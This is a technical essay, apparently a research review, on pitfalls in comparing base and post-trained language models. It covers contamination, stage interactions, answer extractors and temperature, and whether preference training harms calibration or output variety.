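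*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports that, on prompts asking for introspection, the word "experience" appeared at a rate of 15 per cent in the Qwen3 base model and 35 per cent in the chat model. The paper presents this as a sign that post-training amplified a way of talking that was already there. However, earlier Qwen models had instruction data in their pretraining. If Qwen3 did too, some of the 15 per cent could come from that data.

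Clinical researchers have long known this bias, which they also call contamination, meaning that people in the control group receive the treatment. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* gives the example of testing a programme to increase physical activity. If the programme includes a pedometer and the researchers also use pedometers to measure activity in the control group, both groups get part of the treatment, and the estimated effect shrinks towards zero. Dodd and colleagues add that when a trial sets out to show that two treatments are about equally good, contamination makes the hoped-for result easier to obtain. The same applies to the claim that "X was already in the base", because it rests on finding little difference between the two models.

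The parallel with a control group is incomplete because the chat model is trained from the base model, whereas patients in a control group do not later become the treatment group. Contamination in the base model can therefore carry over into the chat model, which is why the formula needs a chat gap.

### Testing the asymmetry

The asymmetry holds only if contamination moves the base towards the chat model without passing it, and post-training shrinks the gap between the two bases. If post-training leaves the gap unchanged, there is no bias. If it widens the gap in the direction of the effect, contamination exaggerates the effect of post-training.

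Developers almost never publish the pair of models needed to check the first assumption, but the video company Bilibili did. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a 1.9-billion-parameter model late in pretraining and continued training it in two runs of 50,000 steps each. The runs differed only in that instructions made up 7 per cent of the data in one of them. The model trained with instructions scored 51.21 on MMLU, against 43.75 for the other, and 28.89 on GSM8K, against 12.81. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scoring 57.80 against 63.21.

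The two full models that Li and colleagues released differed in the opposite direction on HellaSwag, where the one with instruction data scored 80.69 and the one without scored 62.63. They scored each model in two ways and reported the higher result, which makes the reversal harder to interpret. At the least, the direction of the base gap needs checking for each behaviour. The chat gap is unknown here because they built their chat model on the version with instruction data.

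All four terms of the formula are available from an Nvidia experiment. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One saw only general text, while in another a fifth of the mix was questions with worked answers, including some multi-turn dialogues. Both then went through the same SFT and the same reinforcement learning. Treating the first model as $B_0$ and the other as $B_c$, their scores give these values in percentage points:

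| Benchmark | Wanted effect | Observed effect | Chat gap | Base gap | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24.09 | 7.93 | 9.24 | 25.40 | −16.16 |
| MATH-500 | 37.45 | 27.53 | 15.08 | 25.00 | −9.92 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4.10 | 13.35 | 20.22 | 10.97 | +9.25 |
| MMLU | −20.57 | 7.49 | 31.81 | 3.75 | +28.06 |

The asymmetry holds on the two mathematics tests. On GSM8K, post-training added 24 points to the clean base model's score but only 8 to the contaminated one's, so someone who had only the contaminated pair would underestimate its effect. The asymmetry does not hold on the two tests of broader knowledge, where post-training widened the gap between the contaminated and clean models. On MMLU, post-training lowered the clean model's score and raised the contaminated one's, so the difference within the contaminated pair has the wrong sign.

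The 20-point fall on MMLU may be partly an artefact, because Akter and colleagues tested the base models with one evaluation toolkit and the post-trained models with another. A constant offset between the toolkits would distort the wanted and observed effects but cancel out of the bias, since each gap compares two models under the same toolkit. An offset affecting only one model, for example because it had trouble with the required answer format, would not cancel. The contamination was also extreme, with worked answers making up 20 per cent of the contaminated model's pretraining, compared with about 0.2 per cent for the instructions and reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training mix.

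In the comparison of 56 base models by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuning removed almost all of the newer models' lead, so the chat gap was close to zero. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, often rising from chance to well above it. A researcher who fine-tuned only newer models would have greatly underestimated how much fine-tuning can raise scores.

The results probably disagree because the later training covered different material. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on practice material for the test itself, which would bring different bases to a similar level. The SFT data in the Nvidia experiment was 71 per cent mathematics and 8 per cent science, so it did less to even out performance on general knowledge. Even when Akter and colleagues doubled the SFT data for the clean model, it averaged 34.0, below the 37.3 of the weakest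 model whose pretraining had included worked answers.

If this explanation is right, the asymmetry should be most reliable for behaviours that post-training teaches thoroughly and deliberately, such as refusing harmful requests. It should be less reliable for side effects such as poor calibration, because post-training does not train different base models towards the same score.

### Several stages in one difference

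The formula treats post-training as one step, but a pipeline with SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning has three. Writing $B$ for the base and $S$, $D$ and $R$ for the checkpoints after each stage, the total difference splits into:

$$f(R)-f(B)=[f(S)-f(B)]+[f(D)-f(S)]+[f(R)-f(D)]$$

Only the middle term measures the effect of preference training. The terms can have opposite signs, so they can partly or fully cancel in the total. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the 7B version of Olmo 3 Instruct scored 16.5 after SFT, 20.7 after DPO and 14.1 after reinforcement learning. Comparing only the SFT and final models would show a loss of 2.4 points, although DPO raised the score by 4.2 points and reinforcement learning lowered it by 6.6.

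Even a separate measurement for each stage may not give a fixed "effect of DPO" or "effect of reinforcement learning", because the stages interact. Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the 7B Think model with and without DPO beforehand. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they obtained these scores:

| Training | GPQA score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 45.8 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 42.7 |
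| SFT and DPO | 48.6 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 50.2 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the model's score by 3.1 points when it followed SFT directly and raised it by 1.6 points when DPO came in between. These are single runs, so part of the difference could be noise. But *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) collects conflicting reports from other groups on whether SFT helps or limits later reinforcement learning, and describes the outcome of combining the two as hard to predict.

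### Different prompts, settings and scoring

The formula also assumes that $f$ is the same measurement for both models, but the base model often needs a different prompt and may come with different software defaults. For example, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 differ in how they handle the token that marks the beginning of a text. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) describes switching off the default and adding the same token to both inputs by hand.

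That was part of a control experiment. The paper's main analysis gave each instruction-tuned model its chat template and measured the base models at the end of a plain input. The control used the same plain text and measuring position for both versions in six model pairs. In all six, the instruction-tuned version's MLP layers (the parts of the network that process each position separately) still pushed more strongly towards refusal. However, the distribution of this push across the network's depth changed with the prompt context, so the original setup could not show that post-training alone caused that distribution.

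The usual alternative is to give the base model a few worked examples. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) calls the direct comparison unfair, because the base model then sees only a handful of examples of a task, while an instruction-tuned model may have trained on thousands from related tasks. The paper instead looks at whether the two kinds of model succeed on the same tasks.

Without examples, a base model may not answer at all. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum2 scored about zero on the question-answering part of a long-document test during training because it wrote more questions in the same style instead of answering. This is a reasonable way to continue a list of questions, but the scoring program marked every one as wrong. Similar failures could explain some of the results in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), where instruction tuning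 raised scores on a number of tasks from zero to above zero.

#### Where the scorer looks

A base model can also give the right answer and receive no credit. Benchmarks usually use a program called an answer extractor to find the final answer in a model's text. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared base models with versions of them trained only with RLVR on mathematics. This training teaches a model to put its answer in a box, a piece of mathematical markup, and some extractors look only there. On 500 multiple-choice science questions, the measured gain from the training was 30.6 points with one such extractor. On the same outputs, it was 9.8 points with an extractor that also accepted answers stated in a sentence.

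Across four 7B pairs and three benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 with Lyu's extractor, so 82 per cent of the original gain came from format. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, the share was 77 per cent. It was 79 per cent even with a prompt that asked for boxed answers. On a 32B pair trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, because the base model boxed its answers when asked and the trained version rarely did so otherwise. These results show that a scoring rule can produce most of an apparent training effect, but the percentages aren't corrections to published results, because Lyu generated the outputs and chose which extractors to apply to these benchmarks.

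Extractors can go wrong in other ways. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the prompt required the answer on its own line, but the scorer took the last option mentioned in the response. This penalised models that gave their answer and then explained why the other options were wrong. On one test, it gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points. Similar problems may explain Chandak, Goel and Prabhu's finding that papers on reinforcement learning understated models' scores before training. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists the prompt's exact wording, length limits and errors in reading the output as possible causes.

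#### Temperature and reasoning

Most models generate text by sampling from their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model has two possible answers, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.94 and 0.06, and the chance that two samples agree rises from 68 to 89 per cent. If a researcher samples a base model at 1 and a chat model at 0.5, the chat model's answers will look less varied even if the two models have identical weights.

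Models also differ in whether they write out reasoning before they answer. To separate the effect of this reasoning from that of the weights, Karouzos and colleagues ran each Olmo 3 Think checkpoint twice, once normally and once with an empty reasoning block already in place so that it went straight to the answer. Both runs use the same weights, so any difference comes from the reasoning.

#### Discarding incoherent outputs

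Base models sometimes ramble or switch topic, and researchers may drop those responses before scoring. In another invented example, a base model writes 100 responses. Forty are incoherent, and 30 of the other 60 show the behaviour of interest. The rate is 30 per cent if the researcher counts every response and 50 per cent if she counts only the coherent ones. If the chat model's rate is 60 per cent, post-training appears to raise the rate by either 30 percentage points or 10.

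Dodd and colleagues warn against the same practice in clinical trials. Patients who stick to their treatment are not a random sample of those who started it, so excluding those who stop makes the groups less comparable. Prompts that a base model can answer coherently are probably not a random sample either. Lyu avoided the problem by keeping every question and marking unreadable responses as wrong, since an extractor that could skip questions might score higher by skipping hard ones. This works for accuracy but less well for a behaviour such as refusal, because gibberish is neither a refusal nor compliance.

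### Chat models that descend from another base

The observed difference is only meaningful if the chat model was made from the base model it is compared with. If it was made from another base, $B'$, the researcher is measuring $f(P(B'))-f(B_c)$, which includes any difference between the two bases. A shared name doesn't rule this out. Bilibili released two finished bases of the same size and made its chat model from the one trained on instruction data. A researcher who compared the chat model with the other base would count the effect of that data as an effect of post-training.

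Pairs that differ only in the training method being studied are hard to find. Lyu looked for models trained from a named public base using only RLVR, with no SFT or training on another model's outputs in between. Of 22 candidates, ten qualified. Some chat models have no public base. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* left Phi-4 out of its comparison because Microsoft, citing safety concerns, did not release a base version. Studies of released pairs therefore cover only developers who publish both models, and their results may not carry over to other developers' models.

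### What dates can rule out

If a developer collected all of a base model's training text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that text cannot contain ChatGPT's output. The relevant date is that of the newest training text, which can be much earlier than the paper's. OpenAI published its GPT-4 report in March 2023, for example, but the base model's training text could still predate ChatGPT. The most common form of accidental contamination does not affect results on base models this old.

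The argument does not rule out all assistant data. The web already contained some text from earlier language models, though far less than it did later. Instruction collections also existed before ChatGPT. Flan, which is part of Olmo 3's mid-training mix, dates from 2021, and any developer could have deliberately added it to pretraining. Developers began to mention this practice in technical reports in late 2023, but it may be older. Li and colleagues note that developers rarely state whether they used instruction data in pretraining. They also cite a 2023 report in which the Skywork developers suspected that some developers had trained models on GSM8K data without disclosing it.

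Comparing early models doesn't separate the effects of the training stages either. The standard recipe in 2022 was already SFT followed by RLHF, so a comparison of the first and last checkpoints measures their combined effect. The recipe has also changed since then. An early result may be the cleanest available estimate of what SFT and RLHF together did to a base model trained without chatbot text, but it may still be a poor guide to what DPO does today with preference pairs written by language models.

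## Whether preference training destroys calibration

The claim that RLHF ruins calibration goes back to two results, one from Anthropic in 2022 and one from OpenAI in 2023. Both concern the probabilities a model assigns to the options of a multiple-choice question. Newer studies track calibration across training stages, but some of them appear to disagree only because they measure confidence differently.

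### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). For each question, the researcher needs a number between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence in its answer, and a judgement of whether the answer was right. She sorts the questions into $M$ bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

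Here $N$ is the number of questions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of those questions the model got right, and $\text{conf}$ is its average confidence on them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence averages 0.9 and it gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75. On the other 40 its confidence averages 0.6 and it gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

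Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out two weaknesses of this measure. The result depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and a model can score zero even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example, which got 71 questions right, would have an ECE of zero if it reported a confidence of 0.71 every time. For this reason many papers also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so a badly overconfident model can still do well on it.

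Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways. On a multiple-choice question, they can take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 1. A free-form answer has no fixed list of options, so they usually average the token probabilities to correct for length. They can also ask the model to state its confidence in words, such as "I am 80% sure", which is the only measure most users see. A model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and poorly calibrated by another.

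### The two original results

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (July 2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided that the prompt listed the options with their letters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse. A model trained with RLHF was overconfident, but raising its temperature to 2.5 removed most of the overconfidence on several different tests.

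If a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the favourite to about 0.68 and raises the others to about 0.11 each. The favourite stays the same, so accuracy does not change. If a single temperature repairs calibration across many questions, training has mainly made the model's probabilities more extreme, and they still contain most of the information about which answers are doubtful.

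OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published the next year, plots calibration on a subset of MMLU before and after post-training. ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074, a tenfold increase from a very low starting point, which left an average gap of about 7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Like other early comparisons, this one measures the combined effect of all post-training.

Both base models are old enough that chatbot text from the web is not a serious concern. The Anthropic paper came out four months before ChatGPT, and OpenAI's report states that the vast majority of GPT-4's pretraining data ends in September 2021. But OpenAI disclosed that it had mixed parts of the GSM8K and MATH training sets into GPT-4's pretraining data to improve its mathematical reasoning, so the base model in the best-known calibration plot had already been trained on benchmark questions with worked answers.

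This is unlikely to explain the plot, because the two sets made up a tiny fraction of the training text and ask for free-form answers, whereas MMLU is multiple-choice. But OpenAI did not publish the rest of the mix, so we don't know how many multiple-choice exams it contained.

### Why imitation and reward should differ

Training by imitation and training by reward should affect confidence differently, as Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue. A small example shows why. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60 per cent of the time and answer B 40 per cent, and the model cannot tell the two cases apart. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to A. If it trains on the correct answers by next-token prediction, its average loss is

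$$-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q=0.6$. The loss favours exactly the calibrated probability. If the model instead earns a reward of 1 for each right answer, its average reward is

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

which keeps rising until $q=1$. A model that always answers A earns the most, even though it will be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

RLHF does not usually go that far, because developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its average reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the best trade-off is

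$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a model that starts at 0.6 for answer A ends at about 0.92. This formula also suggests why changing the temperature might restore calibration. If rewards rise in proportion to the logarithm of an answer's starting probability, training produces exactly the starting distribution at a lower temperature, and raising the temperature reverses the change. Real rewards will follow that rule only loosely, so we should expect this to restore calibration only partly.

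Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *The Alignment Paradox* that DPO pushes the chosen and rejected responses apart with a pressure that weakens as the margin between them grows but never reaches zero. In principle, conflicting judgements would stop the growth. If 100 people compared the same two responses and 70 chose the first, the loss over all 100 judgements would be lowest at an implied preference of 70 per cent. But preference datasets usually contain one judgement per pair, so there are no conflicting judgements to limit the margin. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call the result preference collapse and propose that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter. This carry-over is a hypothesis, since a growing margin between two complete responses, often to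 ordinary chat requests, does not by itself make a model surer about facts.

The argument for SFT also has a weakness, because imitation fits the model's probabilities to the training responses, which may not reflect how often its own answers are right. If the responses always state facts confidently, including facts the model does not know, the model can learn to give an answer high probability whether or not it has learned the fact. For this reason, Huang and colleagues expect SFT to start narrowing the model's probabilities, whereas Xie and colleagues expect it to improve calibration, and both could be right for different training data.

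### Confident errors in the Tülu 3 and Zephyr lineages

Huang and colleagues tested this on two open model lineages. Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1 8B and goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Zephyr starts from Mistral 7B and goes through SFT and DPO. Each checkpoint answered 22,267 short factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The confidence score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and an answer counted as confident if it scored at least 0.95.

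These are the results for Tülu 3, in per cent. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Checkpoint | Confident and right, of all questions | Confident and wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49 | 0.28 | 4 |
| SFT | 13.25 | 1.16 | 8 |
| DPO | 21.29 | 2.79 | 12 |
| RLVR | 24.62 | 3.83 | 13 |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that confident errors increased by a factor of 13.7, from 63 to 852. Most of that growth comes from the model giving confident answers about four times as often, and most of the additional confident answers were right. The last column is closer to a measure of calibration. A calibrated model would be wrong in at most 5 per cent of the cases where its confidence is 0.95 or higher. The base model met this standard, but every later checkpoint missed it, each by more than the one before.

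DPO was responsible for less than half of the increase. Of the 789 additional confident errors, 195 appeared with SFT, 363 with DPO and 231 with RLVR. In the last column, the largest change came with SFT. This lineage, like Olmo 3's, does not include RLHF in the literal sense, so none of the increase came from it.

The answers in this lineage were about three tokens long at every stage, so the checkpoints are comparable. Zephyr's checkpoints are not comparable in this way, because its answers grew from about 3 tokens in the base model to 10 to 13 after SFT and 29 to 41 after DPO. Its confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The drop after SFT is an artefact of the longer answers. A full sentence contains words such as "the" and "official" that the model could have replaced with others, and these pull the average probability below the 0.95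 threshold even when the model is sure of the fact. With a threshold of 0.80, the SFT checkpoint made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

To avoid the problem of length, the paper also reports the entropy of the first token, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. For Zephyr, it fell from 3.15 in the base model to 1.98 after SFT and 0.70 after DPO. For Tülu 3, it fell from 3.63 to 2.82 after SFT, then to 2.15 and 1.94 in later stages, so almost half of the drop came with SFT. But a model that answers in sentences may have low first-token entropy only because it is sure it will begin with "The". Entropy also doesn't measure whether the answer is right, so a fall in entropy is evidence of miscalibration only if accuracy doesn't rise enough to match the added confidence.

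#### Released pairs and the chat template

The paper reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.017 to 0.097 for five released base models and 0.262 to 0.400 for their chat versions, a much larger gap than in OpenAI's plots. The direction of the effect is the same throughout, but the exact sizes are unreliable because some of the paper's results conflict. It gives the Mistral base an accuracy of 28.5 per cent on one question set and 45.1 per cent on the other, but 52.3 per cent on the two together, which is impossible because a combined score cannot be higher than both of its parts. It also gives the Llama 3.1 base 38 confident errors in the comparison of pairs but 63 in the lineage.

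Much of the gap depends on the prompt. For three pairs, Huang and colleagues counted confident errors with and without the chat template:

| Model | Base, with two worked examples | Chat model, with its template | Chat model, with the bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The paper concludes that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence, but its own counts do not support this for Llama and Qwen. Removing the template eliminated 85 per cent of the increase for Llama and 66 per cent for Qwen, compared with 49 per cent for Mistral. The weights do matter, since the last column is still several times higher than the first for all three models. But the comparison does not isolate their effect, because the bare prompt also left out the worked examples that the base model received.

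#### More DPO on the same model

In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues varied only the amount of preference training. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct with DPO on 3,000 preference pairs for up to ten passes. Confident errors rose only from 1,615 to 1,630 in the first pass, but reached 2,409 by the eighth. Between the first and tenth passes, ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and accuracy fell from 47.6 to 42.9 per cent. Because this model is overconfident, the drop in accuracy would explain roughly a third of the rise in ECE.

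A repeat of the experiment used a version of DPO that caps the margin between the two responses. After eight passes, this model made 1,559 confident errors, 35 per cent fewer than with ordinary DPO, and its accuracy had not fallen. This supports the idea that unlimited margins cause part of the damage. The cap did not prevent all of it, as ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363 over the ten passes. On Qwen3 8B, the margin did not grow out of control even with ordinary DPO.

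Developers normally use far fewer than ten passes, and one pass had almost no effect here. But the starting model was already post-trained and badly calibrated, so the experiment shows what additional DPO can do but not what the first round did.

### SFT, GRPO and DPO on identical questions

Xie and colleagues compare the training methods more directly. They started three runs from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using SFT in one, DPO in another and GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, in the third. All three used the same 35,000 examples, drawn from seven tasks such as yes-or-no questions about a passage, multiple-choice questions and grade-school mathematics, and each ran for 1,600 steps. On tasks with fixed options, confidence was the rescaled probability of the chosen option. On the others, the model first answered, then received the question "Is this answer correct?", and its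 confidence was the rescaled probability of "Yes". The averages over the seven tasks were:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO both reduced calibration error (ECE) relative to the starting model, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although the paper's abstract says that both "degraded confidence reliability". SFT improved calibration far more than either, as the theory predicts.

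Reward training probably did no further harm because little calibration was left to damage. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning. When Xie and colleagues sorted its answers to the yes-or-no questions into ten equal bins, nine of them had an average confidence of 1.000, while accuracy in those bins ranged from 65 to nearly 100 per cent. Confidence cannot rise above 1, so any gain in accuracy narrows the gap between the two. After GRPO, accuracy on these questions was 3.3 points higher and ECE was 0.029 lower. The experiment therefore cannot show what DPO or GRPO would do to a well-calibrated base model, which is the case that the claim about preference training concerns.

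The effect of SFT on calibration depends on what the model imitates. The training examples behind the SFT result came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, and they included cases in which the model judged its own answers, some right and some wrong. The model was therefore practising what the researchers later scored. Imitation should produce good calibration in this situation, because the training answers are correct labels for the questions at hand. SFT on general chat data need not do so, and in the Tülu 3 lineage it doubled the share of confident answers that were wrong.

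DPO training used the same data in an unusual form. The rejected response was a random wrong option for the fixed-option tasks and an empty string for mathematics and trivia. A model can learn to prefer any answer to an empty one without learning much about which answers are right, so the experiment provides little evidence about DPO on realistic pairs.

Despite these limits, the results show that a chat model's calibration can depend heavily on its last stage of training, whatever preference training did before. A short round of SFT after reinforcement learning reduced the ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 without lowering average accuracy.

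### Confidence before and after reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning add a further difficulty because their confidence can change as they write. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One learned through SFT to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. Another learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The third learned through on-policy distillation, in which it wrote its own solutions and the larger model supplied target probabilities for each token.

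Their confidence score is higher when the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. Because it does not estimate the chance of being right, ECE does not apply, so they tested whether the score was higher on easy problems than on hard ones. Before any reasoning, the average AUROC was 0.594 for the starting model, 0.526 after SFT, 0.320 after reinforcement learning and 0.644 after distillation. A value of 0.320 means the model tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail.

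After reasoning, the ranking was nearly the opposite. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, first among all solutions and then among the most confident 10 per cent. Using only the most confident solutions raised the reinforcement learning model's accuracy from 57.4 to 62.8 per cent, but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8 to 54.4 and the distilled model's from 58.5 to 53.5.

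The score before reasoning depends only on the first token of the response. Reinforcement learning may have trained the model to open its responses in a habitual way, in which case its confidence in that token would indicate little about the problem. The test problems were also all mathematical, and the rewards came from checking answers rather than from preference data. Still, the same training made one confidence score misleading and another more useful than any of its rivals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward training simply destroys a model's ability to represent its own uncertainty.

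### How much a temperature change repairs

If preference training mainly stretches the scale of confidence, as the 2022 result suggested, then adjusting a single temperature setting should also correct the calibration of newer models. Xiao and colleagues tried this on four chat models, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two other sets. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from between 0.142 and 0.201 to between 0.060 and 0.113. The adjustment removed between two fifths and three fifths of each model's error, but left all four much worse calibrated than GPT-4's base model.

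The chosen temperature also helped one model much more than the other on new questions. On ARC, which the researchers had not used to choose the temperature, Vicuna's ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.022, but OLMo 2's fell only from 0.133 to 0.116. A user who does not know what kind of question will come up cannot rely on a single temperature.

These four models are not typical. Xiao and colleagues chose them for their notably bad calibration and passed over the official Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent. Their description of Vicuna as a product of RLHF is also questionable, because its developers made it by supervised fine-tuning on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. If Vicuna had no preference training of its own, its ECE of 0.142 again points to SFT on chat data as a cause of overconfidence.

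AUROC also suggests that post-training leaves much of the information intact. Xie and colleagues tested five open models before any further training. The models' average AUROCs ranged from 0.749 to 0.810, even though their average ECEs ranged from 0.111 to 0.256. Their probabilities were too extreme but still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. One of the five, GLM-4 9B, had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four tasks with fixed options, so strong overconfidence is not universal among recent releases.

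### Whether question formats make the base look better

If practice on questions and answers has lowered the base model's calibration error, then by the bias formula, post-training looks more harmful than it is. Such practice could plausibly lower the error, because a base model that has read many exam questions followed by their correct answers has, in effect, been trained to give each answer letter its calibrated probability.

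The best evidence that this could happen comes from a method for repairing calibration. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct letter as the response. For the Tülu 3 model, ECE fell from 0.195 to 0.024, while accuracy rose only from 62.3 to 64.1 per cent. The fine-tuning therefore changed the model's confidence much more than its knowledge of the subjects. Part of the improvement carried over to ARC, where the model's ECE fell from 0.121 to 0.069. A few thousand questions in the right format can thus change calibration a lot, and a mid-training mix may contain far more than that.

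This does not show that it happens in pretraining. The fine-tuned models started out overconfident, whereas a base model trained on ordinary text may already be well calibrated and have little to gain. A rough comparison between model families doesn't support the idea either. In the results for released pairs, the Qwen3 base models had ECEs of 0.042 and 0.066, compared with 0.018 for the Llama 3.1 base, even though Qwen3's predecessors had instructions in their pretraining data. But those were free-form questions, the families differ in many other ways, and the figures come from the paper whose results conflict. A proper test would measure ECE on two base models that differ only in their instruction data, such as the pairs that Bilibili and Nvidia trained.

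The two original results depend less on training with multiple-choice questions than newer results do. GPT-4's base model had seen some benchmark questions in training, but in a different format from the test. For a base model released in 2025 or 2026, a low expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions could be due much more to training on similar questions.

### What survives, and for which measure

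Judged by their token probabilities, chat checkpoints are usually more overconfident than their bases on multiple-choice questions and short factual answers. Researchers have found this in models from several developers, with and without a chat template. The evidence only partly supports attributing it to preference training. In the one lineage with comparable answers at every stage, the model became more overconfident after SFT, again after DPO, and again after RLVR. Further DPO on an already overconfident model increased its overconfidence only after many passes.

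Preference training does not destroy calibration, even for token probabilities. Adjusting the temperature removes much of the calibration error, and a short round of SFT on labelled questions can remove nearly all of it. The probabilities of post-trained models also still rank right answers above wrong ones much more often than chance.

None of these experiments supports the original claim for confidence stated in words, because none compared it across training stages. That comparison would be hard to make, since a base model may not respond sensibly when asked how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite findings that the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models is sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities. They also cite an argument that benchmarks encourage guessing, because "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. A reward that scored answers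 the same way would discourage a model from expressing doubt, whatever its probabilities were.

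## Whether preference training reduces the variety of outputs

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, published by Conjecture and on LessWrong in November 2022 by a researcher writing as janus, compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The post reported that text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer every time. Its title originally ended with "due to RLHF".

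When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there was no one answer to the question, often giving each token a probability above 99 per cent. Replies from the base model, davinci, varied. When janus rewrote part of a text-davinci-002 reply and let the model continue, it often produced the same closing sentence, word for word. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature partly repairs the damage to calibration, but it did not usefully increase variety. The replies hardly changed at 1.4 and soon became incoherent at 1.9.

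Janus later heard from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the post that announced the correction, pointed to OpenAI's newly published description of the method. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003.

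Janus had wrongly inferred from the behaviour that the model was trained with RLHF, because such confidence in one outcome seemed foreign to next-token prediction and natural for reinforcement learning. Janus had also discussed the behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and none had objected. SFT can therefore produce a collapse that experienced users mistake for an effect of RLHF, so behaviour alone is not enough to identify the training stage responsible.

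The correction does not rule out RLHF as a cause. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models. If OpenAI had trained some of those models with RLHF, SFT on their outputs could have passed on RLHF's effects.

A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in the RLHF model. A commenter on the post had the opposite impression from reading samples, and added that davinci might not be a fair baseline for text-davinci-002. Outsiders could not settle this because they did not know what data OpenAI had used for either model.

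### Measuring variety

Researchers who measure variety usually draw several outputs for one prompt and compare them in pairs. To compare meanings, they use an embedding model, which turns each output into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar content point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. $K$ outputs form $N=K(K-1)/2$ pairs. If $c_{ij}$ is the cosine for outputs $i$ and $j$, the mean embedding distance is

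$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j}(1-c_{ij})$$

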